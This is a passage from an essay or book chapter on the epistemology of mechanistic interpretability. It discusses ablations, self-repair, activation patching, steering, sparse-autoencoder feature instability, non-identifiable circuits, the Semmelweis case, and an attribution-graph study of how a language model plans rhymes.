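Adding the two separate results would suggest that the heads account for only ten verdicts, although together they produce all 100. In the 90 reviews with both words, the verdict is *overdetermined*, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* warns that tests of what happens without a component will overlook such causes. One remedy is to measure each head's effect before and after ablating the other, then take the average. Ablating the adjective head changes five verdicts if the verb head is working and 95 if it isn't, so its average effect is 50. The verb head's average effect is also 50, so the two add up to 100.

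In the example, both heads are active before the ablation, whereas in *self-repair* a component changes its behaviour because another has been ablated. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated an attention layer in a language model and found that another layer compensated. To their surprise, this also happened in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with missing parts.

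In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes. Self-repair still occurred when they used text from the full training distribution instead of one narrow task. It restored only part of the head's direct effect, and it varied greatly between prompts. On some prompts the other components overcorrected, more than cancelling the effect of losing the head. A researcher therefore can't correct for self-repair by multiplying every measured effect by the same number.

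Rushing and Nanda attribute some of this self-repair to a step in which the transformer rescales the final residual stream to a standard size before computing its output. This kind of repair doesn't require a backup component. Suppose one head contributes 20 to the margin before rescaling and everything else contributes 30. If the model divides the total by 10, the margin is 5, and the head's share is 2. If ablating the head makes the residual stream smaller, the model might divide by 9 instead. The margin is then 30/9, or about 3.3, so it falls by about 1.7 rather than 2.

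A second source is a small set of neurons that perform what Rushing and Nanda call Anti-Erasure. If neurons normally cancel part of what a head writes, ablating the head also stops the cancellation, so the output changes less than the head's contribution would suggest.

Freezing later components can distinguish self-repair from overdetermination. Suppose that one head adds 3 to the margin, and a backup head adds 2 only when the first is missing. Ablating the first head lowers the margin by only 1, but ablating it while holding the backup at its normal output lowers the margin by 3. With overdetermination, holding the second head at its normal output would make no difference, because that output is already enough to produce the verdict. The researcher would have to ablate both heads to change the verdict.

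An intervention can also make a component look more important than it is by disturbing the rest of the system. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which briefly silencing one brain region disrupted singing at once, but singing recovered after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits that could work without the region once they had time to adjust. A network with fixed weights cannot adjust, so an ablation may similarly measure how badly later layers respond to an unfamiliar input.

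*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* also points out that causal dependence need not be transitive. Suppose that a feature raises a head's output from 1 to 3, and that a later neuron is active whenever this output is above zero. Ablating the head turns the neuron off, but ablating the feature only lowers the head's output to 1, so the neuron stays active. A circuit diagram with arrows from the feature to the head and from the head to the neuron would show each connection correctly, but it would be wrong to read it as a causal path from the feature to the neuron.

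SAEs create another kind of false negative when they split a concept among several features. If one feature responds to praise for films and another to praise for food, ablating either may have little effect on the model's output for a general review. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a specialised feature may also absorb a broader concept. The feature labelled "positive sentiment" may then be inactive on a positive text while the specialised feature carries that information, and ablating the specialised feature would affect more than its label suggests.

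### Edits outside the natural range

The network's weights come from training on activations that real text produces, so its response to other activations may reveal little about how it normally works. Suppose that a sentiment feature with value s adds

0.1s + ReLU(s − 10)

to the score for "positive", and that s lies between 0 and 3 in real reviews. Raising it from 0 to 3 adds 0.3 to the score. Raising it from 0 to 20 adds 12, of which 10 comes from a neuron that is silent on every real review. A researcher who tested only the large edit would overestimate the feature's importance and attribute most of its effect to the wrong part of the network.

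Ablations can also give a feature a value that never occurs naturally. If a feature is 0 in half of all reviews and 4 in the rest, replacing it with its mean sets it to 2, which no review produces. Even copying values from real runs can create a combination that never occurs. Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the whole activations of the adjective and the verb from one film review into its opposite, which created an unnatural mixture of the two reviews. In one Pythia model, patching these activations at two of the layers had about 120% of the effect of swapping the entire review.

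Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Grant and colleagues, who distinguish unnatural activations that make no difference to behaviour from those that trigger hidden pathways. Only the second kind can produce a misleading effect, so a researcher needs to know whether later layers respond to what is unnatural about the edit, as well as how far the edit has moved the activation.

### Controls and what they miss

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend several controls for edits to SAE features, each of which tests a different explanation of the result:

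| Control | What the researcher does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Null edit | Runs the editing procedure without changing the feature | The procedure itself affects the output |
| Matched random direction | Moves the activation just as far in a random direction | Any change of this size would have the effect |
| Natural values | Uses values from real texts and varies the strength | The effect appears only at extreme values |
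| Off-target measurement | Measures outputs that should stay the same | The edit changes more than the named concept |

A null edit matters most when a researcher replaces an activation with an SAE's reconstruction without adding back what the SAE missed.

A patch along a random direction is a fair control only if it moves the activation as far as the patch along the learned direction does. Suppose the activations for two reviews differ by a vector of length 10 in a space of 768 dimensions. Patching along a learned direction might move the activation by 8, but patching along a random one would typically move it by less than 0.4, because a random direction captures so little of the difference. The random patch would probably have no effect even if the network were sensitive to any large change. A fair control would add a random vector of length 8.

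An off-target effect can count against one causal claim about a feature without counting against another. If adding a sentiment direction to a review also makes the model write in French, the direction is not specific to sentiment, but it still affects sentiment. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore advise choosing controls to suit the claim rather than following a checklist.

A dormant pathway can pass all four controls. In the example with three numbers, a null edit changes nothing, and a random direction in a large network would rarely have the intended effect. The patch gives v a natural value, taken from the run on input A, although the activation as a whole is unnatural. The patch may also affect only the intended output. To detect the problem, the researcher has to test the direction's parts separately or check which components normally write to the direction and which read from it.

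### "We can steer with it, so it is real"

Steering results show only that a direction can affect a model's behaviour, not that it normally does, so they are less direct evidence for a feature than they often appear. If a researcher adds a direction to the activations and the model becomes cheerful or changes language, this does not establish that she has found the variable the model uses for mood or language.

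Steering is in one respect weaker evidence than patching, because it adds a direction whether or not the direction's value ever varies. A patch has an effect only if that value differs between the two inputs. In the example with three numbers, adding (0, 1, 0) to the activation for input B raises the output from 0 to 1, even though the second number is zero on both inputs. A dormant direction can therefore steer a network without a disconnected part.

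Directions that steer a little are also easy to find. For small changes, adding c units of a direction d changes the output by c(w · d), where w is again the gradient. About half of all random directions will raise the output, since w · d is as likely to be positive as negative. Most raise it only slightly, but a researcher can increase c or search for a direction with a larger effect. Successful steering is therefore informative only if the direction works much better than others of the same length, at a strength that occurs naturally. Even a high score on editing facts needs this comparison, since Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with strictly random directions did fairly well at that task.

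Editing a model's weights can change its answer to a factual question without revealing where the model stores the fact. The ROME method makes a small edit to one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Peter Hase and colleagues found that such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation based on their finding that a ROME edit is approximately equivalent to an intervention on one direction in the layer's activations. When they removed the part of this direction that doesn't affect the rest of the network, the intervention almost completely stopped working. The edit can therefore create a route to the new answer in a layer that had no role in recalling the old one.

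It is also unsafe to infer that a feature isn't real because it steers badly. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss CLaS-Bench, a benchmark that tests how well steering methods make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. The score combines whether the answer is in the right language with whether it is relevant. Steering with a direction calculated directly from the difference between average activations scored 84.5, while a similar method using SAE features scored 42.3.

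The direct method's better results are a good reason to prefer it for controlling the model's language, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the SAE's features correspond to variables the model uses. The best direct result came from layer 20 and the best SAE result from layer 25, and SAEs were available for only some layers, so the difference may partly reflect where the researchers intervened. A direction built for the task can also combine everything that distinguishes one language from another, while an SAE may have divided the same information among many features. Steering with a few of those features could then work badly even if the model uses all of them.

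## When several mechanisms pass the same tests

A circuit can pass every control a researcher thinks of, and a different circuit might pass them all too. The researcher can claim to have found *the* mechanism only if no other circuit would have done as well. In networks small enough to check the alternatives, researchers usually find many circuits that do equally well.

### Two circuits that agree on every permitted test

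One example is a network that computes XOR (exclusive or), which takes two inputs, A and B, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The network has two hidden neurons. Neuron p is on when A is 1 and B is 0, and neuron q is on when B is 1 and A is 0. Two researchers agree about these neurons but propose different circuits. In one, the output is 1 when *at least one* neuron is on, and in the other, when *exactly one* is on.

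No input turns on both neurons, so the circuits agree on all four inputs. Suppose the researchers can also ablate p, q or both by setting them to zero. An ablation can't turn a neuron on, so the circuits still agree on all 16 combinations of input and ablation.

The two circuits belong to the same *equivalence class*, the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. A question is *identifiable* if the evidence and the stated assumptions leave only one answer to it. "What does the last step compute?" is not identifiable here, but "What happens if we ablate p when A is 1 and B is 0?" is, because the output falls from 1 to 0 in both circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the same holds for real networks, where researchers can measure a component's well-defined effect and still not know whether the mechanism is located there.

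The class also depends on which interventions the researchers may use. If they may patch activations, they can copy p from a run with A = 1 and B = 0 into a run with A = 0 and B = 1. Both neurons are then on, and the circuits predict different outputs.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how large such classes can be. They trained very small networks to compute logic functions such as XOR and searched for explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they listed the subnetworks, ran each one in isolation, and kept those that always gave the right answer. They then looked for logic gates that fitted the activations of each neuron in these circuits. In the algorithm-first search, they wrote formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold each formula's intermediate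 values with perfect interchange accuracy.

One XOR network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, contained 85 perfect circuits. Each had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000. In the algorithm-first search, Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas on this network, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". Both passed, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways.

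As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm in exactly one place. These figures leave out networks where the search found nothing. The circuit counts are too low because the search skipped circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

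Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left fewer spare neurons, but adding functions beyond the fourth made no significant difference. Training to a much lower error reduced the number of algorithms only modestly.

But many of these explanations hardly differ. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 valid interpretations, each of which specifies where to divide every neuron's activations into 0 and 1 and which gate the neuron then represents. The 24 interpretations divide the activations in only six different ways. Interpretations that share a division differ only in what their gates output for combinations of inputs that never occur, just as "at least one" and "exactly one" differ only when both inputs are 1. In the same network, four of 56 formulas for XOR passed the algorithm-first test.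 All four are versions of "A or B, but not both", two of them with a redundant step.

Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. But a network with spare neurons might contain the algorithm twice, and then both descriptions would be true. The network in which both formulas passed is a more serious case, because the two formulas have different intermediate steps. So there is good evidence that rival mechanisms can pass the usual tests, but the raw counts exaggerate how many there are.

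Nobody can list every circuit in a large network. Méloux and colleagues trained a smaller network, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone. If the earlier layers contain even one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209.

### A map that does the computing itself

A researcher who uses interchange interventions to test a program against a network needs a map from the network's activations to the program's variables. Distributed alignment search uses a linear map. It rotates the activations so that some of the new coordinates hold the variable, swaps those coordinates between runs, and rotates back. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* what happens if the map can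 be any reversible function of a layer's activations.

They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map can align any network with any algorithm. Two of the assumptions help explain why. Different inputs must produce different activations, and for every possible output there must be some activations that lead to it.

An untrained layer might turn the four possible inputs to XOR into four arbitrary lists of activations. The map from activations to the program's variables can work like a lookup table, assigning each list the right values of "A or B" and "A and B". When the researcher swaps in a new value of "A or B", the map converts the result back into whatever activations lead to the output the program predicts. The map is then computing the whole program, and the layer only has to keep the inputs distinct.

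The formal definition requires the program and the network to give the same answers to ordinary inputs, but in practice Sutter and colleagues got high scores even from networks that could not do the task. Non-linear maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy in randomly initialised networks on a task about whether pairs of objects match. These maps reached 100% in randomly initialised language models on the task of choosing the name that a sentence has not repeated. They also scored highly in the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't perform this task.

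If researchers allow only linear maps, the test can fail, so passing it is informative. But they must then assume that the network stores its variables linearly, and there is evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. If they allow more complex maps, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers who use probes face the same problem, since a complex enough probe can learn the task itself.

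One of their results suggests a partial solution. As the Pythia models trained, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect score. A researcher could report the simplest map that works on the trained network and compare it with the simplest one that works on an untrained network of the same design. If a simple map succeeds only on the trained network, the score reflects something the network learned. Even then, another program might score just as well with an equally simple map.

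### Dictionaries that find different features

If a network had one true set of features and SAEs could find it, SAEs with different sizes or different random starting values should agree on at least the features they have room for. Two studies tested these predictions.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and made of features that can't be divided further. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Reconstruction improved when the smaller SAE had missed the information in the new feature, and got worse when the smaller SAE already contained it. They found many features of both kinds, so the smaller SAEs were incomplete and not just less detailed.

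Larger dictionaries have a different fault. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with one. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but training rewards SAEs for using few features at a time, so it favours the nine combinations even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

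Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training further SAEs on the feature directions of an existing one. A feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They doubt that larger SAEs will produce a canonical set of features, and are not sure that canonical features exist. They recommend trying several sizes to see which best suits the task.

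In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. The SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, differing only in their random starting values. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. Ten times as much training reduced the unstable share only to about 8%.

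The unstable features mattered less. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and word fragments appeared more often in their descriptions. To allow for their lower activity, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. Removing the stable features still harmed both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more.

Although individual unstable features rarely reappeared, together they occupied roughly the same subspace in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial activations built from 100 known directions. They spread 80 through a 32-dimensional space and put the other 20 in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Each SAE recovered the plane but represented it with a different set of directions, just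 as charge and sentiment span the same plane as positive and negative sentiment.

This shows that shared subspaces can produce unstable features, but as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that they produce all the unstable features in GPT-2. The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also large, with an effective dimension about 60% of that of the whole activation space, so knowing that a feature lies in it doesn't narrow down the feature's location much.

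Stability does distinguish features a network has learned from features an SAE can find even in an untrained network. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though some features still had high interpretability scores. But a stable feature need not be one the network uses. If SAE training favours "blue square" over separate features for "blue" and "square", all 96 SAEs might learn "blue square" whether or not the network uses that combination.

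### Whether explanatory virtues can break the tie

Simplicity helps exclude some explanations but is less useful for choosing among those that remain. A limit on the map's complexity rules out lookup tables, and a preference for small circuits rules out circuits with parts that do nothing. But in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation.

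For the coloured shapes, measures of simplicity give different answers. The nine-feature dictionary uses fewer features at a time, the six-feature dictionary is smaller, and both need the same number of bits to describe an object. Fruitfulness is more helpful. Suppose the training data contained no green triangles. The six-feature dictionary could still describe one by combining "green" and "triangle", whereas the nine-feature dictionary would have no feature for it. If the network's activations for a green triangle are the sum of the "green" and "triangle" directions, the six-feature dictionary has predicted something new.

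Sometimes no explanatory virtue gives us a reason to prefer one mechanism over the others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with an input X that is 0 or 1. Components A and B both copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either of them is 1. Three circuits reproduce the network's output when everything outside the circuit is set to zero: A alone, B alone, and A and B together.

If we prefer the smallest circuit, two candidates remain, A alone and B alone. Exchanging A and B leaves the network unchanged but turns one explanation into the other. Any preference that treats A and B alike must therefore rank the two explanations equally, whether it concerns simplicity, unification or prior probability. If we give the two circuits equal prior probabilities, their probabilities will stay equal however many inputs we test.

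The preference for small circuits also excludes the circuit that describes the network correctly. The network computes Y from both A and B, and the circuit that contains both is the largest of the three.

Explanatory virtues can favour one component over another without giving a reason to think that the other is inactive. A defender of these virtues could reply that two components in a trained network are rarely exact copies. One attention head might have larger weights than another, or take part in more behaviours, and a researcher who values unification could prefer the head that does more. But if both heads contribute, she would be wrong to conclude that only one does.

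### Whether further interventions can break it

An intervention on a single component settles the example. Let X be 0, and set A or B to 1:

| | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the network | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction of A alone | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction of B alone | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction of A and B together | 1 | 1 |

If the circuit contained only A, changing B would have no effect. Only the circuit with both components is consistent with both results. Testing whether each circuit can reproduce the behaviour was not enough, because that test doesn't measure what the components outside the circuit can do.

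Adding a test either shrinks the set of explanations that fit all the results perfectly or leaves it unchanged, so a researcher can't make her explanation unique by running fewer tests. In the ideal case, each new test would rule out half of the remaining explanations, and 20 tests would be enough to reduce 910,000 explanations to one.

Experiments that work so well are hard to find. In the example, we knew in advance that there were two routes from the input to the output. In a large network, some routes may be active only on certain inputs, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the interventions that separate them as an open problem. Méloux and colleagues found several algorithms that scored perfectly even under interchange interventions, which are more demanding than ablations.

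The interventions that separate rival circuits can also be unnatural. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 makes A and B differ, which never happens in the unedited network. The patch that separated "at least one" from "exactly one" also turned on two neurons that are otherwise never on together. When the rivals agree about every state the network reaches by itself, researchers can distinguish them only by putting the network in a state it never reaches by itself. A researcher who rejects all unnatural edits therefore cannot choose between such rivals. This may not matter if her claim is only about what the network does on ordinary inputs, but it does if she wants to predict what happens when someone modifies the network.

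More interventions don't help when the map is unlimited, because the theorem of Sutter and colleagues already allows every possible intervention on the program's variables. Limiting the map helps in that case, but it doesn't help with two redundant components, because both are simple to describe. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accordingly recommends restricting the permitted explanations when too many models fit the same data, and more targeted interventions when the network has several routes to the same answer.

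### What to claim when the tie remains

Joshi and colleagues recommend claiming only that the mechanism belongs to an equivalence class, the set of mechanisms that pass the same tests. If A alone and B alone both fit the results, a researcher should report that either route is enough to produce the behaviour and that her tests can't show which one the network relies on. Other researchers can then see which experiment to run next.

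How small the class has to be depends on the intended use of the result. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a linear classifier still works if the features are mixed linearly. Steering may require only the right group of directions, even if the individual directions within the group remain uncertain. Editing a single piece of knowledge, though, requires the individual features.

Sometimes a researcher can prove in advance how small the class will be. Joshi and colleagues describe an SAE trained on the differences between paired texts. It provably recovers the concepts that change between the texts, up to order and scale, if those changes are varied enough. But it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together. With a guarantee like this, researchers know which property of the data to check, which they can't learn from a good reconstruction score.

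A list of 910,000 explanations is of little use, so a natural next step is to claim only what they have in common. Philosophers of physics defend a similar position, *structural realism*, which holds that we should believe a successful theory's claims about structure but not its claims about the nature of things. In the first XOR example, both circuits include the same two detectors, so a researcher can claim those and leave the last step open. For unstable SAE features, she can claim the subspace but not the individual directions. The dispute over networks that reorder five objects ended similarly, when a later account explained why both teams had been right about individual neurons.

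Shared structure can be hard to state, however. The circuits "A alone" and "B alone" have no component in common. All they share is that a copy of the input reaches the output, which tells us little about how the network is organised. Researchers can also compare only the explanations they have thought of, and one they missed might not share the structure.

Another response is to treat features as instruments and judge them by their usefulness. Joshi and colleagues attribute a version of this view to Neel Nanda and others, who in 2025 proposed a programme of *pragmatic interpretability*. They suggest that researchers choose measurable tasks where success would advance a goal they care about, and judge methods by how the model behaves on those tasks rather than by scores such as reconstruction error. If a direction helps developers detect harmful requests, they can use it without deciding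 whether it is the model's own variable. A constructive empiricist could accept this, since it doesn't require belief in anything hidden.

Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is useful only if it carries over to the real one. They cite probes built on SAE features that failed when the data changed. Two explanations may do equally well on the test even though only one works on new kinds of text. The objection doesn't refute the pragmatic programme, because its supporters can test a tool under more varied conditions. But to predict where the tool will fail, they need to know which explanations their tests have ruled out, which is again the question of identifiability.

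A realist holds that the network implements one particular algorithm, whether or not anyone can identify it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this view when they say the ur-explanation is unique. Ties don't refute it, since the tests may be too weak to tell the mechanisms apart. In the example with A and B, the network used both components, but the researcher had not run the experiment that would show it. But as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* observes, a realist who claims to have found the algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, so she has more reason than anyone to care about identifiability.

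Realism is harder to defend when no possible intervention could distinguish the rival mechanisms. "A or B, and not both" and "not (both or neither)" are different formulas, but we can read the same neurons as computing either one by swapping the labels 0 and 1. A realist could say that these are two descriptions of one algorithm, which seems right. She would then be a realist about the class of equivalent formulas, not about any one of them. If she insisted instead that the network implements only one of the formulas, she would have to explain what difference that makes to what the network does.

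## Using explanation and intervention together

Suppose a researcher swaps the value along a sentiment direction between the two film reviews in each of 100 pairs, and the network's verdict reverses every time. The swap may have changed a variable the network normally uses, activated a pathway it doesn't use on ordinary text, or changed something other than sentiment. All three explanations predict the reversals, so she can't determine from the reversals alone which one is true.

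Any claim about reviews she didn't test also goes beyond her result. If she drew the 100 reviews at random from a large collection, statistics can support a limited claim about the whole collection. If the swap worked on fewer than 97% of the collection, the chance of 100 reversals in a row would be less than 5%. But this calculation doesn't cover restaurant reviews or reviews in French, because her sample contains none. To predict whether the swap will work on those, she needs an explanation of why it works, for example that later attention heads read sentiment from this direction whatever the topic.

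Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, describe a case where such an account helped. Researchers found that they could make CLIP, a model that matches images with text, misidentify an apple by sticking a label with the word "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this problem. The researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to written text about it. This made it easy to explain the mistake and predict how CLIP would treat other written labels.

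Explanatory reasoning also depends on interventions, because recordings alone often can't distinguish a feature that causes an output from one that only shares an earlier cause with that output. So there is a good case that researchers need interventions to separate rival explanations, and need explanations to say what an intervention has shown and how far the result extends. A strict interventionist would accept the need for interventions but reject the need for explanations.

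### Deaths in two maternity wards

Both sides use Lipton's example of Semmelweis to support their view. Semmelweis inferred that medical students were infecting women in one of his hospital's two maternity wards. The students trained in the first ward and midwives trained in the second. Bird, in *Eliminative Abduction*, describes two experiments that Semmelweis tried before he suspected the students' hands. Women in the first ward gave birth on their backs and women in the second on their sides, so he had women in the first ward give birth on their sides too. A priest also walked through the first ward on his way to give dying women the last rites, and some people thought this frightened the other patients into illness. At Semmelweis's request, the priest took a different route. Neither change reduced the deaths.

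Semmelweis chose both experiments because the hypotheses they tested, unlike overcrowding, would have explained why the wards differed. Bird points out that overcrowding might still have helped explain why anyone gets childbed fever at all.

Semmelweis got the decisive idea after his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died from an accidental wound received during an autopsy, with the same symptoms as the women. Bird thinks this death was weak evidence. The leading theory at the time was that bad air caused many diseases, and its supporters could use it to explain why malaria was common near marshes, why cholera was worse at sea level and why childbed fever came in waves. If Semmelweis had ranked the theories by how many kinds of facts they explained, bad air would have come first. Kolletschka's death mattered because it drew Semmelweis's attention to a difference between the wards that he had overlooked.

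In May 1847, Semmelweis ordered the students to wash their hands in a chlorine solution. Bird gives these average death rates:

| | First ward | Second ward |
|---|---|---|
| 1841–1846 | 9.92% | 3.88% |
| 1847–1858 | 3.57% | 3.05% |

The rate fell by 6.35 percentage points in the first ward and by 0.83 points in the second. An improvement that affected the whole hospital equally would therefore explain only a small part of the fall in the first ward. The rates in 1848 were 1.2% and 1.3%, according to *Inferring and Explaining*.

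Bird separates Semmelweis's claim that the students infected the women during examinations from his claim that the infection came from "cadaveric matter", or particles of the corpses. In Bird's view, the evidence established only that the wards differed because of something on the students' hands that washing removed. The claim about cadaveric matter was plausible but false, since the cause was bacteria.

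Editing a sentiment direction has the same limit, because it can show that something in the direction affects the verdict, but not that this something is sentiment.

### Whether explanation only proposes hypotheses

Lipton argued that Semmelweis could not have relied on Mill's method of difference alone, because many things in the hospital besides the hand-washing must have changed during those months. Lipton thought Semmelweis picked out the hands because infection from them would explain the results best.

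Scholl (2014), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in the Catch-22*, replies that a control experiment can account for other causes even if nobody knows what they are. He imagines a badly wired house where any switch turns on all the lights. You can test one switch by leaving it alone for a while, watching the lights, and then flipping it. If the lights almost never come on while you leave the switch alone but do come on when you flip it, the switch is very probably a cause, even if you don't know how many other switches there are.

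Semmelweis defended himself in much the same way. A critic in Copenhagen objected that seven months with few deaths might just be a lull, since the disease came and went. Semmelweis later answered that there were now twelve years to consider. If some unknown cause often produced the disease independently of the students' hands, its effects should have appeared in that time.

On this view, explanation suggests what to test, and the tests provide the justification. Scholl distinguishes between building an explanation out of established results and believing something because it would explain a lot, and he thinks that scientists who do the first can look as if they are doing the second. Bird reaches a similar conclusion about the best cases, in which experiments rule out every hypothesis except one. Scientists can then accept the remaining hypothesis without asking how good an explanation it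 would give. Bird calls this "Holmesian inference".

Scholl's argument is even stronger for neural networks than for hospitals, because a researcher can run the same review twice, with and without the edit, and no unknown cause can act in only one run. However, he admits that a control can't reveal a fat-handed intervention, which sets off a second cause every time. The hospital results were also compatible with traces of the chlorine solution curing the disease. Scholl says that only further research could settle such questions, and that anyone who trusted the best explanation would have believed in cadaveric matter.

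That is a good reason not to substitute an appealing explanation for an experiment. But an edited direction could carry many things besides sentiment, and nobody can test them all. A researcher who stops after a dozen controls has judged the remaining possibilities unlikely, partly by asking how well each would fit with everything else she knows about the network. Scholl claims only that the method of difference can play a substantial role in experiments, and he expects some hard cases to need inference to the best explanation. Claims about untested kinds of text seem to be such cases. The strict position is most convincing for claims that a stated edit changes a stated output on texts like those in the sample.

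### A calculation with three hypotheses

Bayes' theorem shows how the two kinds of support can combine. The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose that a direction in a network's activations predicts its verdicts, and that a researcher considers three hypotheses:

- *Natural cause:* the network uses the direction to reach its verdict.
- *By-product:* something earlier produces both the direction's value and the verdict, and the direction has no effect.
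- *Dormant route:* changing the direction can change the verdict, but only by a route that ordinary text leaves inactive.

Before looking at the results, she gives these hypotheses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. She might base these probabilities on how simple each hypothesis is, on what researchers have found in similar networks, or on how many routes bypass the layer.

She then finds that the direction's value correlates with the verdict on another thousand reviews. All three hypotheses make this equally likely, so her probabilities don't change. Next, she patches the direction from one review into another, and the verdict reverses. She thinks the chance of this was 0.8 if the direction is a natural cause or has a dormant route, and 0.1 if it is a by-product. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance gives 0.32 for a natural cause, 0.16 for a dormant route and 0.04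 for a by-product, which add up to 0.52. The new probability of a natural cause is 0.32/0.52, or about 0.62.

Finally, she designs a patch that changes only quantities that differ between real reviews and leaves the activation in a state that real reviews produce. A dormant route would probably stay inactive under this patch, so she lowers the patch's chance of success if the route is dormant to 0.1. The patch also reverses the verdict.

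| | Natural cause | By-product | Dormant route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After the correlation | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After the ordinary patch | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| After the patch within natural variation | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

(The rows may not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding. The last row assumes that, under each hypothesis, the result of one patch doesn't affect the chance of the other succeeding.)

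If she had repeated the ordinary patch instead, the probability of a natural cause would have risen only to 0.66. More repetitions could never have raised it above two thirds, because a natural cause and a dormant route predict the same result for that patch, and she began by thinking a natural cause twice as likely as a dormant route.

Her starting probabilities still matter, though less than they did. A colleague who began with 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 would assign a probability of 0.59 to a natural cause after the same two patches. One more independent test like the last one would raise that to 0.92. Explanatory considerations therefore have the most influence when there are few discriminating tests, which is also when they are hardest to check.

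The calculation also shows that the experiments can't distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same results. Suppose the 0.4 for a natural cause consisted of 0.3 for "the direction carries sentiment" and 0.1 for "the direction carries whether the reviewer recommends the film". Both versions predict the same results from both patches, so their probabilities end at about 0.70 and 0.23, still a ratio of three to one. To tell them apart, the researcher would need reviews that praise a film without recommending it, or the reverse. No result can raise the probability of a hypothesis she never thought of, because it has no column in the table.

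### How a model plans a rhyme

Real cases rarely come with such numbers, but we can still ask which evidence supports which claim. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, writes a rhyming couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected to find that the model improvises, waiting until the end of the second line to choose a word that rhymes and makes sense. The alternative was that it picks "rabbit" before it starts that line.

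They first built a more readable substitute for the model by training a second network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers using 30 million features, few of which are active at a time. For each prompt, they copied the attention patterns from the original model and added correction terms for the substitute's errors. They then calculated how strongly each feature affected the others and removed the unimportant connections, which left an *attribution graph*.

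In the graph for "rabbit", the important features were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for words that rhyme with "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these promoted "rabbit" as the last word. This surprised the researchers and gave them a new hypothesis.

Lindsey and colleagues treat such graphs as hypotheses because they describe the substitute model rather than Claude. They tested this one in Claude itself by suppressing the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" from another poem. The edit changed the probability of the last word only when made at the line break. This result strongly favours planning, because if Claude improvised, there would be little reason for the line break to matter more than other tokens.

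The graph traces what happens without any edit, but in a substitute for the real model. The edits were made to the real model, but they can push features to values that ordinary text would probably never produce, so by themselves they can't rule out that the effect came through a dormant route, one that is inactive on ordinary text. The two results are more convincing together, because a dormant route would have to start, by coincidence, from the same features and at the same token that the graph had identified in an ordinary run. They aren't fully independent, though, because both rely on the same dictionary of features.

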